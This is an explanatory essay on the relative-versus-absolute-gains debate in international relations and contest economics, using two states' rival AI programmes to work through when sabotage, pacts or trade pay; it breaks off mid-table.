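# Relative and absolute gains between states, and when sabotaging a rival's technology pays

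## States without a common government, and two ways of counting gains

A state's absolute gain from a policy or an agreement is what it gains itself, whatever others gain. Its relative gain is its own gain compared with a rival's. Scholars of international relations argued about the distinction through the 1980s and 1990s, mainly in debates over trade, finance and arms control. Economists who study contests have worked on the related problem of when a competitor does better by damaging a rival than by improving its own performance, usually with employees, firms or athletes in mind.

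Suppose two states, A and B, each have a fixed budget for artificial intelligence. Each can spend it on its own programme (chips, electricity, researchers, training runs) or on setting back the other's, for instance by breaking into its data centres and corrupting the models in training. The last part of A's budget would either raise A's capability by two units or lower B's by three. If A counts only its own capability, it spends the money on its own programme, since anything spent on attacking B would be wasted. If A counts only the gap between the two programmes, it attacks, because that moves the gap by three units rather than two. Most governments presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, so it matters how much weight they put on the gap and why.

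### Anarchy and the question of who gains more

Both sides of the debate about gains start from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that because states cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to a higher sovereign, they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. If A promises to stay out of B's data centres and then breaks in, B has no court or police to turn to. Oye also observes that states under anarchy have engaged in arms control as well as arms races, and have agreed tariff truces as well as fought trade wars, so we cannot predict from anarchy alone what A and B will do.

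Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of the neorealist school, that the lack of a common government gives states reason to compare their gains. He reasoned roughly that nobody will rescue a state that others attack, so each state has to see to its own security, which depends on how strong it is compared with those who might attack it. Wealth and technology gained today can later become military strength. A state that feels insecure therefore has to ask who will gain more from a proposed deal, as well as whether both sides will benefit. Waltz gave the example of a gain that two states split two to one, where the state with the larger share might use the extra to damage or destroy the other. Suppose a joint research agreement would make A's AI programme 10 per cent more productive and B's 20 per cent. On Waltz's view, the agreement could leave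 A in a worse position even though its own programme had improved.

John Mearsheimer, a later realist, argued with little qualification that states in a realist world "must be motivated primarily by relative gains concerns" when they consider cooperating (quoted in Keohane and Martin 1995, *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*). Keohane and Martin point out that he also admits exceptions, for example where nuclear forces that could survive a first strike make aggressive war unlikely. This is a large concession, because it limits his general claim about states to those in dangerous circumstances.

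### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The opposing school is called neoliberal institutionalism, or cooperation theory. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes it as a cluster of arguments about whether and how states might cooperate for mutual advantage despite anarchy. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepts the realist assumption that states are rational and self-interested, but tries to show that realist pessimism does not follow from it.

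His main tool is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

Suppose A and B agree not to interfere with each other's AI programmes. The table uses Keohane's numbers, with A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

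| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the pact** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the pact, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 2 by breaking it too and only 1 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both break the pact and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each by keeping it. In a single game, as Powell (1994) points out in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, A does not need to guess what B will do. The standard definition further requires that steady cooperation (3) beat an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (the average of 4 and 1, or 2.5). The numbers also assume that attacking the other programme leaves the attacker better off in a single round, which nobody has yet shown for AI.

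Keohane notes that if the two prisoners belong to the Mafia, one who confesses can expect to be killed soon after leaving prison, so silence becomes the best choice for both. States have no such enforcer. Keohane asks what could partly take its place, and his first answer is time.

Suppose A and B face the choice every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's. B keeps the pact in the first year and then does whatever A did the year before, a strategy called "tit for tat" that the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied. If A always keeps the pact, it gets 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If A breaks the pact every year, it gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). With these payoffs, keeping the pact is at least as good for A whenever δ is one half or more, which gives A a selfish reason to leave its rival alone.

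The other answer is institutions, meaning standing bodies and agreed rules such as the trade regime or NATO. Keohane and Martin argue that institutions supply information, make agreements easier to reach, make commitments more credible and help states settle on one of several possible bargains. They add that institutions can ease the fear of unequal gains as well as the fear of cheating, for example by disclosing what each ally spends on its forces. If A and B gave an inspectorate access to both their AI programmes, it might ease both fears.

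It is less clear how far this applies to sabotage. Tit for tat requires B to notice the breach, and B may mistake a covert intrusion that sets its training back three months for bad engineering. A must also care about the next round. If A expects one good year to put it permanently out of B's reach, B's threat to retaliate the year after will do little to deter it. Keohane would recognise these limits, since he argues that cooperation depends on the value of future rewards and on the other side's willingness to retaliate.

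The problem is harder if A and B care only about the gap between their payoffs. Each payoff in the table then becomes the difference between the two, so mutual restraint and mutual attack are both worth 0 to each state, while a one-sided attack is worth +3 to the attacker and −3 to the victim. A pact of mutual restraint therefore gains them nothing over mutual attack. Repetition does not help, because the punishment for breaking the pact is a return to mutual attack, which leaves the offender no worse off than keeping it would have. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict perfectly, but they regard this as an obvious and rather special case. In their view, the importance of relative gains varies with the number of major powers and with whether military technology favours attack or defence. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that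 concern for relative gains rarely blocks cooperation when the joint benefits are substantial or more than two states are involved.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied for the realists that neoliberals had misunderstood how anarchy affects states' willingness to cooperate. Grieco treated concern about gaps between states as part of what states want, while Powell traced it to the threat of force. This difference matters in practice for A and B because a fear of attack might fade if attack became harder, but a dislike of falling behind might not.

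### Contests and sabotage

Economists study rivalries like the one between A and B as contests. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines a contest as a situation in which players spend resources to win a prize and cannot recover them, whatever the result. Examples include patent races, lobbying, competition for promotions, and wars. Effort is the resources a player spends to raise its own chance of winning. Sabotage is a deliberate act that uses a player's own resources to damage a rival's performance or chance of winning. Since the players' chances must add up to one, lowering a rival's chance raises the others'.

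Chowdhury and Gürtler give a very pure example of sabotage. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen who sold nothing. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed, which left the market open for Patterson's machines later. Chowdhury and Gürtler also discuss a case closer to AI, William Baumol's model of an innovation race in which one firm can sabotage another's research. This harms the other firm and may also deprive the public of the innovation's benefits.

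Under this definition, a saboteur expects a material benefit. That separates sabotage from punishment, which people often inflict out of fairness or to uphold a norm, and from nastiness, which is destruction for its own sake. If A wrecks B's data centre because B broke a treaty, and expects no material benefit, that is punishment. The survey acknowledges that the line between sabotage and punishment is easy to blur, since a powerful player can bend the norm to suit itself and then "punish" a rival for violating it.

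Most contests that economists study have an organiser, such as an employer or a sports league, that sets the prize and can penalise fouls. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that war has none. An employer worried about sabotage can narrow the pay gap between winners and losers, or dismiss the culprit. Under anarchy, nobody has that kind of power over A and B. If A considers sabotaging B, the only drawbacks left are the effort and expense of carrying it out and hiding it, and whatever B and its friends do in return.

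States have several other ways of competing over technology, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Act | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Improves its own technology | The United States beat the Soviet Union to a crewed Moon landing with the Apollo programme |
| Espionage | Copies a rival's secrets and leaves the rival's work intact | The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union |
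| Denial | Withholds inputs the rival needs, without damaging what it already has | The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 |
| Sabotage | Damages the rival's performance or prospects, at a cost to itself | The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran |
| Preventive war | Uses open force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later | Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, a single preventive attack and not a full war |

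This report treats denial as separate from sabotage because the two work differently. A state that denies a rival chips gives up sales, while a saboteur pays for an operation. The target of denial keeps everything it has built and can look for another supplier or learn to make the chips itself. In the working-paper version of *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gurtler (2013) instead count denying a rival access to resources as one means of sabotage. That view has some merit, since a programme short of chips and one with broken chips may end up equally far behind.

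Espionage is also hard to classify. The published survey lists the theft of information as an example of sabotage, citing the Watergate break-in. But if A steals B's training methods and uses them to build a better model, A has improved its own performance and B still has its methods. That looks more like an easy form of effort than like sabotage. If A steals the floor plan of B's data centre in order to cut the power, the theft is the first step in sabotage. A preventive attack, such as the bombing of a reactor, fits the economists' definition of sabotage. It differs in that the victim knows at once who did it and may respond with war.

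### Refusing a deal and paying to harm

Keohane mentions together two kinds of behaviour that both look like concern with relative gains but are different acts. Mercantilist governments have manipulated trade to damage each other's economies. Governments that want "positional goods" such as high status may turn down mutually beneficial cooperation if it helps others more than themselves.

Suppose a trade in AI components would give A two units of capability and B five. If A refuses, it gives up two units to keep five from B. Now suppose A can spend two units' worth of its budget to destroy five units that B has already built. Compared with doing nothing, the attack also leaves A two units worse off and B five. If only these numbers mattered, a government that refuses the trade should also be willing to launch the attack.

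The arithmetic leaves out most of what would worry A's leaders. A trade needs both states' consent, so A can always refuse, and refusal leaves B where it was. An attack requires a way into B's programme and leaves B with less than it had. B may then retaliate against A's programme, which it has much less reason to do over a declined offer. A refusal is also easier to reverse, since A can agree to the trade a year later but cannot undo the destruction of a data centre.

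A can judge a trade by comparing the deal with no deal, but when it considers sabotage it must also ask what else its budget could buy. Sabotage has to benefit A more than spending the same money on its own programme would. Waltz, Grieco and Keohane were arguing about whether states would pass up shared benefits for fear that a rival would gain more. Even if the realists were right about every refused deal, that would not settle whether A should spend the next unit of its budget on sabotaging B's programme or advancing its own.

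## Concern about gaps as something states want

Whether A should refuse a deal with B, or sabotage B's programme, depends on how much A minds falling behind. Waltz had described the worry about rivals' gains in words, without specifying how strong it was. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* included it in a formula for what states want, though the formula is much milder than the claims he made alongside it.

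### From anarchy to refusing a deal

Grieco, like Waltz, held that under anarchy, nobody will protect a state from attack or enforce promises made to it. He thought the neoliberals had focused mainly on enforcement and neglected the danger of attack. In his view, this danger makes a state put its survival first and watch how its capabilities compare with those of possible enemies. Cooperation can change that comparison, because a partner may turn its gains into capabilities and later become an enemy. Grieco concluded that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit cooperation if it expects its partners to gain more, even if it would gain a great deal itself.

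Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) quotes Grieco's term for such states, "defensive positionalists". They are positional because they care about their place compared with others, and defensive because they mainly want to stop others from gaining on them.

Grieco also objected that the neoliberals, including Keohane, had added to the realist premises their own assumption that a state cares only about its own payoff. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* cites Arthur Stein, a theorist on the neoliberal side, who acknowledged that this is a liberal view of self-interest and not a mercantilist one. A neoliberal could answer that the payoffs in a game should already include everything a player cares about, including fear of rivals. But someone would still have to specify how that fear enters the payoffs, which Grieco at least tried to do.

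His argument is weakest at its last step. If B might turn its gains into weapons, A has a reason to count those gains as a loss to itself, but this doesn't show that the loss will always exceed what A gets from the deal.

### The formula and what moves k

Grieco's formula is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and U is the value the state places on the outcome. The coefficient k, which is always above zero, is the state's gap sensitivity: how much it minds each unit by which its partner gains more. The neoliberals' state has a k of zero, so that U is simply V.

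Suppose a joint research agreement would give A 10 units of AI capability and B 20. If A's k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 to A, so A signs. If k is 2, the agreement is worth 10 − 2 × 10 = −10, so A refuses, even though it would gain 10 units.

Multiplying out the bracket gives U = (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by (1 + k) gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W, which ranks outcomes in the same order. The fraction k/(1 + k) is the rivalry weight, ψ. Each unit B gains cancels out ψ units of A's own gain. If refusing the deal would leave both states where they were, A signs whenever its own gain is more than ψ times B's. The table applies this to a deal that gives A 10 units.

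| Gap sensitivity (k) | Rivalry weight (ψ) | B's gain at which A becomes indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

ψ stays below one however large k becomes, so a state with these preferences always values gaining a unit slightly more than its rival losing one. This limits how attractive sabotage can be when it takes as many resources per unit as progress.

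Grieco expected k to vary from one relationship to another. It is low in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of independent states that no longer expect to fight each other, and it rises as relations approach a state of war. Grieco lists five things that make k larger:

- The partner is a long-term adversary rather than a long-time ally.
- The issue is security rather than economic well-being.
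- The state's relative power has been falling rather than rising.
- The state or its partner can easily convert gains on the issue into capabilities on the same issue.
- They can easily carry those capabilities, and the influence that comes with them, over to other issues.

An agreement between old adversaries to share methods for training military AI would score high on most of these. A flood-forecasting project between allies would score low. But Grieco insisted that k stays above zero even between allies, because they may not remain allies.

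The list is sensible, but it doesn't give the size of k. We can infer from it that A's k is larger against B than against an ally, but not whether the two values are 10 and 1 or 0.2 and 0.1. In the second case, A would sign almost any agreement with either state.

### What a large k does to the prisoner's dilemma

In the earlier pact, A and B agree to leave each other's AI programmes alone. Each gets 3 a year if both keep it and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 1. Grieco's formula does not change the values when both keep the pact or both break it, because the two states' payoffs are equal. But breaking the pact alone is now worth 4 + 3k, and keeping it alone is worth 1 − 3k. When k is 1, those values are 7 and −2.

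This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a larger k makes cheating more tempting, so the states need more patience to resist. If B plays tit for tat, A will keep the pact only if it values next year's payoff at no less than (1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k) of this year's. That fraction is one half when k is 0, as before. It rises to 0.8 when k is 1 and to about 0.97 when k is 10. A government with a k of 10 that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would break the pact, and so would its rival.

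The extra temptation to break the pact comes entirely from the 3k that a state gains from getting ahead, which makes "defensive" a poor description of it. Grieco wrote that gaps against a state matter more than gaps in its favour, but his formula applies the same k to both. Suppose instead that A dislikes falling behind but places no value on a lead. Breaking the pact while B keeps it is then worth 4, as it was originally, and A needs no more patience than a state that ignores the gap. A would still hesitate to sign if it doubted B's word, because keeping the pact while B broke it would leave A much worse off. A state that only fears falling behind therefore needs reassurance about B, but one that also values a lead has an added reason to break the pact itself.

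A pact with unequal benefits can fail at a much lower k. Suppose B's programme has more to lose from sabotage, so that mutual restraint gives A a payoff of 3 and B a payoff of 5. The table lists A's payoff first in each pair, with the payoffs for k = 0 before the arrow and those for k = 1 after it.

| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | 3, 5 → 1, 7 | 1, 6 → −4, 11 |
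| **A breaks the pact** | 4, 1 → 7, −2 | 2, 2 → 2, 2 |

With k at zero, both states face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Once k passes one half, A prefers mutual attack to mutual restraint and no longer wants the pact. With k at 1, for example, A gets 2 from mutual attack and only 1 from mutual restraint. B therefore cannot deter A by threatening a return to mutual attack. B would still like a pact that both states kept, but it won't keep one that A will break, so neither state cooperates, however patient they are.

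Under Grieco's formula, two states cannot both dislike a deal that leaves both better off. If A falls behind, B has both its own gain and a favourable gap, which gives it a reason to compensate A for joining. If B could hand over one unit of its benefit, each state would get 4 from the pact and would prefer it to mutual attack, whatever its k. Snidal similarly suggests, in a passage Lieshout quotes, that a larger state may win over a reluctant smaller one by offering it more than an equal share. The difficulty is finding a form of compensation, because B can transfer money or chips more easily than safety from sabotage.

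Formal modelling also gives some support to the idea that concern about gaps slows agreement without making it impossible. Ebina (海老名, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), modelled governments that choose who will negotiate for them. However strongly they cared about relative gains, repeated negotiation could bring them to an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other. But governments that cared strongly improved their bargains more slowly and had less incentive to negotiate again.

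### Lieshout's test of the formula

Lieshout checked whether Grieco's formula supports the rule that a state refuses deals from which its partner gains more. He considered a state that expects 25 units from an arrangement while its partner expects 60. The state should refuse under the rule, since it would fall 35 units behind. If its k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. That is above zero, so the state cooperates, even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

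The example is close to the threshold, since the same state would refuse if its k were 0.72. Lieshout presents the mismatch as a problem when k is no more than 1 or when the gap is small, but it arises at every value of k for some unequal deals. If the partner in his example gained 26 units instead of 60, the state would cooperate unless its k were above 25. Grieco introduced k to show that cooperation is harder than neoliberals thought, but it makes cooperation easier than his own rule does.

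Lieshout concluded that the formula does not adequately represent what realists believe. That seems too harsh, because only the flat rule in words fails the test, and his replacement for the formula is nearly the same. He gives a weight λ to the state's own payoff and the remaining 1 − λ to the difference between the payoffs, which simplifies to V − (1 − λ)W. If λ equals 1/(1 + k), this is Grieco's formula on a different scale, and a state would rank outcomes in the same order under both.

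Grieco seems to have moved in that direction. Lieshout notes that in Grieco's 1990 book, *Cooperation among Nations*, a state refuses to cooperate if gaps will "substantially favor partners", and k is above zero in "virtually all" cooperative relationships, with a possible exception for allies facing a clear and immediate threat. Lieshout finds this wording more ambiguous, but it is also closer to the formula.

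His other, more damaging objection is that Grieco compares what the two partners would gain but neglects what would happen to them without a deal. Lieshout gives the example of a state that faces destruction by a common enemy. It may hate that an alliance benefits its ally far more, but it will join anyway. Conversely, a state that would gain more than its partner may still refuse because it is better off with things as they are.

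Counting V and W as changes from what would have happened otherwise fixes this. The fix matters a great deal for technology, where a rival usually advances even without an agreement. Suppose an agreement would give A 25 units of AI capability and B 60, but B would reach 50 of those by itself within the same period. Refusing would then deprive B of only 10 units and A of 25. A should sign whatever its k, as long as it trusts its estimate of what B can do alone. A's hawks and doves would probably argue about that estimate and hardly at all about how much A minds falling behind.

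Lieshout also disagreed with Grieco about when states mind gaps most. He argued that sensitivity falls when one state is far more powerful than the other, since the strong state has little to fear and the weak one avoids provoking it. In his view, near-equals would watch each other most closely, especially if events are hard to predict. In a note, he quotes Snidal as finding it plausible that concern peaks between rough equals, although Snidal's own model used the simpler assumption that the smaller state of any pair worries more. If the leader in AI offered a lopsided deal to a country several years behind, Lieshout would expect that country to be fairly relaxed about the gap, while in Snidal's model it would be the more reluctant of the two.

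### How more states dilute the problem

Most of the examples so far involve two states and a prisoner's dilemma. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) argued that concern about relative gains matters most under these conditions. He agreed with the realists that this concern impedes cooperation between two states and gives realists a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that it matters much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and even less with more than two competitors.

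The effect of concern about gaps depends on the original game. Suppose A and B consider staffing a hotline for accidents involving AI. If both staff it, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one does, it wastes its money and gets 1, while the other still gets 2. A state that ignores the gap has no reason to leave the hotline unstaffed when the other staffs it, since it would get 2 instead of 3. Under Grieco's formula, leaving it unstaffed would be worth 2 + k, because the other side has wasted its money. That beats 3 only if k is above 1, in which case the hotline becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This fits Snidal's remark that relative gains can justify treating anarchy as one. In the sabotage pact, by contrast, states are tempted to cheat even if they ignore the gap.

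The following arithmetic illustrates the role of the number of states, but it is not Snidal's own model. Suppose A compares its gain with the average gain of all its rivals, and its k is 1. It can make Lieshout's deal, which gives A 25, B 60 and the other states nothing.

| Number of states | Average gain of A's rivals | Value of the deal to A | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 25 − (60 − 25) = −10 | Refuses |
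| 5 | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 | 25 − (15 − 25) = 35 | Signs |

With two states, A falls 35 units behind its only rival. With five, A still falls behind B but pulls ahead of the other three, and ends up 10 units ahead on average. A would refuse only if B gained more than 200 units, compared with 50 when the two were alone.

The effect is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile even for states that care only about the gap. Suppose each pair of states can strike a balanced deal worth 3 to each partner. With two states, the deal leaves the gap at zero, so they have no reason to make it. With five states, if only A and B strike a deal, each gains 3 while its four rivals, including its partner, gain an average of 0.75, which puts it 2.25 ahead. The three outsiders would then want deals too. If all ten pairs strike one, every state gains 12 and none is ahead, but a state that cancels one of its deals falls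 2.25 behind the average of the others, so none has a reason to cancel.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that A gives its four rivals equal weight. Suppose only B could threaten A, and A puts 90 per cent of the weight on B's gain. The original deal is then worth 25 − (54 − 25) = −4, and A refuses it with five states as it did with two. With k at 1, A refuses whenever B carries more than about 83 per cent of the weight. A's decision therefore depends on how many serious rivals it has, which may be far fewer than the number of states. Snidal allowed for something like this when he wrote that relative gains may shape cooperation where a few states are the most central actors. If A and B had the only two advanced AI programmes, some 190 other countries would do little to make them cooperate.

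### The exchange of 1993

Grieco disputed Snidal's result in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a set of comments and replies. He objected that Snidal's model rests on assumptions that let Snidal avoid the realist arguments. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

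Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof meant to show that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases, does not depend on the assumptions that concerned Grieco. If it holds, the result is harder to dismiss as a product of those assumptions. But a proof about a model cannot show how real governments divide their attention among rivals, and the arithmetic above suggests that how much relative gains matter can depend on that division. By the end of the exchange, Snidal and Powell were both presenting their work as a contribution to a theory that draws on both realism and neoliberalism and pays attention to context.

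### Where does the concern come from?

Suppose A turns down a deal and an analyst explains that A has a high k. If the only evidence for the high k is that A turned down the deal, the analyst has explained nothing. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a political science teacher, draws on Powell and R. Harrison Wagner to make a broader version of this complaint. Economists assume that monopolists and competitive firms alike maximise profit, and they explain the firms' different behaviour by the markets they face. In the debate over gains, each side instead made a different assumption about what states want and then defended it. Evidence about behaviour cannot easily settle such an argument.

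Hard bargaining is also poor evidence of a high k. As the post points out, when two states divide something fixed, such as disputed territory, whatever one gets the other loses. A state that cared only about its own share would therefore bargain just as hard as one that also resented its neighbour's share.

Anarchy cannot explain why the United States watched the Soviet Union's gains more closely than it watches Canada's, because anarchy does not vary. The United States had no government above it in its dealings with the Soviet Union in 1960, and it has none in its dealings with Canada now.

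Grieco's list of what raises k gives him a partial defence against the charge of circularity. An analyst can check whether a partner is an old adversary, or can turn its gains into weapons, before seeing whether a state accepts a deal. But most of the items on the list are reasons to expect that a partner could use its gains to do harm, so that danger is the explanation and k only measures its effect. The post credits Powell with the point that even if states do care about relative gains, how much they care is an outcome that a theory has to explain. Powell himself assumed that states do not dislike gaps, and asked when the threat of force would make them behave as though they did.

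## Concern about gaps as a result of the threat of force

States sometimes refuse deals that would benefit them, even if they do not dislike gaps in themselves. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes this to the constraints states face. When states can use force, an advantage over a rival today can become an absolute gain tomorrow, because the stronger state can take what the weaker one has. Whether gaps matter then depends on how much a state would lose by fighting.

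### Cheap wars and expensive wars

In Powell's model, two states decide how far to cooperate over trade and can also attack each other. A state that has gained more than its rival is more likely to win a war between them. The pact between A and B to leave each other's AI programmes alone illustrates this reasoning with simpler numbers than Powell's. As before, each state gets 3 a year if both keep the pact and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each values a payoff next year at 90 per cent of the same payoff this year.

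Now suppose that either state can attack at the end of the first year, and that each state's chance of winning equals its share of that year's total payoffs. If both did equally well, each has a one-half chance. If one got 4 and the other got 1, the first has a four-fifths chance. The winner can exploit the loser from then on, getting 4 every year while the loser gets nothing. In the table, c is the amount that fighting subtracts from A's payoff, and 36 is the present value of getting 4 every year from the second year onwards.

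| What A does while B keeps the pact | Total payoff to A |
|---|---|
| Keeps the pact for good | 30 |
| Keeps the pact for a year, then attacks | 3 + 0.5 × 36 − c = 21 − c |
| Breaks the pact and never attacks | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Breaks the pact for a year, then attacks | 4 + 0.8 × 36 − c = 32.8 − c |

If war costs 10, A does best to keep the pact. If war costs 1, A does best to break the pact and attack, which gets it 31.8. A switches when the cost falls below 2.8. A's preferences and the condition of anarchy are the same in both cases, and A never cares what B gets.

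B reasons the same way. When the losses from fighting are small, if B kept the pact, A could pull ahead in a year and then attack, so B breaks the pact too. Both end up with 20 instead of 30. They don't go to war, since neither would gain by attacking an equal, but the possibility of war has kept them from cooperating. An observer who saw them turn down a pact worth 3 a year to each might well conclude that they cared about relative gains. Powell could therefore treat much of the disagreement between the two schools as special cases of one model, in which states behave roughly as neoliberals expect when the losses from fighting are too large for force to be used, and as realists expect when those losses are small.

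Repetition sustained the pact in the original game because B could retaliate the next year, but B cannot retaliate if it no longer exists. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* points out that the game changes if either state can permanently destroy the other. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Tit for tat cannot protect them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who trusts the other may be killed before he can retaliate.

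The threat of force may also explain where Grieco's k comes from. Suppose A and B will later bargain over something worth 100, and each unit by which A's gains exceed B's raises A's share by half a percentage point. Each unit of the gap is then worth 0.5 to A, as in Grieco's formula when k is 0.5. If the stake were worth 400, k would be 2. If neither state could use or threaten force, k would be zero.

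### How far rivals can disarm

In the example above, a good year turned directly into military strength, but real governments have to decide how much to spend on arms. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, arms can be used to deter an attack or take territory, and they also affect how the states settle other disputes. For example, a better-armed state might get its way more often over fishing rights. Both states are therefore tempted to arm, but if they arm equally, neither gains influence and both have spent money on arms.

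The states would therefore like to agree on smaller forces, but they are limited by Fearon's "war constraint", the requirement that neither state would do better by attacking. The constraint is endogenous, meaning that how tightly it binds depends on what the states do.

In a made-up example, A and B each have an income of 100 a year and openly spend the same amount on arms. Either could secretly add 12 units of arms before attacking, and its chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined arms. The winner takes over both countries, has an income of 130 a year after the damage of the war, and no longer needs an army. The loser has nothing. The table leaves out the one-off cost of the secret build-up, which is small when spread over many years.

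| Yearly arms spending by each state | Yearly value of peace | Attacker's chance of winning | Expected yearly value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.77 | 100 |
| 9 | 91 | 0.70 | 91 |
| 15 | 85 | 0.64 | 84 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.62 | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.58 | 76 |

Peace holds if each state spends between 9 and 20. Below 9, a surprise attack is too likely to succeed. Above 20, the army is so expensive that each state would rather gamble on a war that might rid it of its rival and of the need for an army. Fearon argues that arming to deter an attack therefore also makes peace less valuable to the state that arms. This makes that state more dangerous to its rival, which may then have to arm more as well.

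The lowest level of arms these two states can agree to and keep is 9 units each, even though both would prefer zero. If war did more damage, so that the winner had only 120 a year, they could go down to 4 units each. If war stayed as it was but the secret build-up could reach 14 units instead of 12, no level of arms would keep the peace. So a modest improvement in either state's ability to prepare in secret could matter more than a large difference in income, and inspectors who made secret preparation harder would benefit both states considerably.

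In Fearon's model, states pay for arms even though they know each other's aims, so better communication alone would not save them the money. In the usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, states arm because they cannot be sure that others, like them, want only to keep what they have.

### Answering a rival's gain with arms

If states can choose how much to arm, a state that fears its partner's gains can still accept a trade deal and spend part of its own gain on defence. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, objected that realists had ignored this possibility. The state is better off with the trade as long as it does not have to spend its whole gain on defence.

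Suppose trade brings A 10 units and B 30. If B spends a tenth of its gain on arms, A can match those 3 units and keep 7, so it should trade. Matching B would cost A more than the 10 it gained only if B spent more than a third of its gain. Unless B spends that much, A has no military reason to turn the deal down, even though B gains three times as much.

More generally, A profits as long as the fraction of B's gain that B spends on arms is smaller than A's gain divided by B's. In peacetime, most governments spend only a few per cent of national income on their armed forces. If B spent 5 per cent of its gain on arms, A could match that spending and still profit as long as B gained less than twenty times as much as A. Morrow concluded that concern with relative gains should not block trade even between rivals. This result is stronger than Snidal's because it holds when there are only two states.

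The argument assumes that A can see what B is building and can build a response before B can use it. If B's new missiles are ready in one year and A's defences take three years to build, A is in danger for two years, however much it earned from the trade. The argument also assumes that A can close the gap with money. It can if B has bought more tanks, but perhaps not if B has learned to make a weapon that A's engineers do not understand.

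A must also be able to match B's arms for less than it gains from the trade. If A needs two units of defence to offset each unit of B's arms, it profits only while B spends less than a sixth of its gain on arms. If A needs only half a unit, it profits until B spends two thirds. How much defence A needs depends on weapons and geography, and can't be worked out from the terms of the trade.

Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) model countries that trade while disputing the ownership of resources such as land, oil or water. At some world prices, free trade can lead these countries to increase their spending on arms by more than they gain from trade. If trade earns each country 10 but leads each to spend another 12 on arms, both lose 2. They may trade anyway, because free trade is always an equilibrium in the model and sometimes resembles a prisoner's dilemma. In *Trade Interdependence,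 Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) similarly object that the familiar argument that trade brings peace leaves out arming.

This weakens Morrow's conclusion that trade between rivals should go ahead, but it gives little support to the realist view of unequal gains. Two countries that gained exactly the same from trade could still waste all their gains on arms. The quarrel over resources causes this waste, so settling that quarrel would help more than dividing the gains more fairly.

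### Why a declining state might not wait

Morrow's weakest assumption is that the threatened state has time to respond. If it doesn't, it may prefer to fight now, but Fearon pointed out in 1995 why that is puzzling. War destroys things, so two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. If they dispute something worth 100, have even chances of winning and would each lose 10 in a war, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

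Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff about it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it will have later. The commitment problem matters more here because it can arise even when each side knows the other's exact strength and aims.

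Suppose state A is declining and state B is rising. They dispute something worth 100 in each of two periods. Each loses 10 if they fight, and the winner keeps the whole stake in both periods. If A waits, B can offer it at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second period B will be stronger and will offer only what A could get by fighting then.

| | A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1 |
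|---|---|---|
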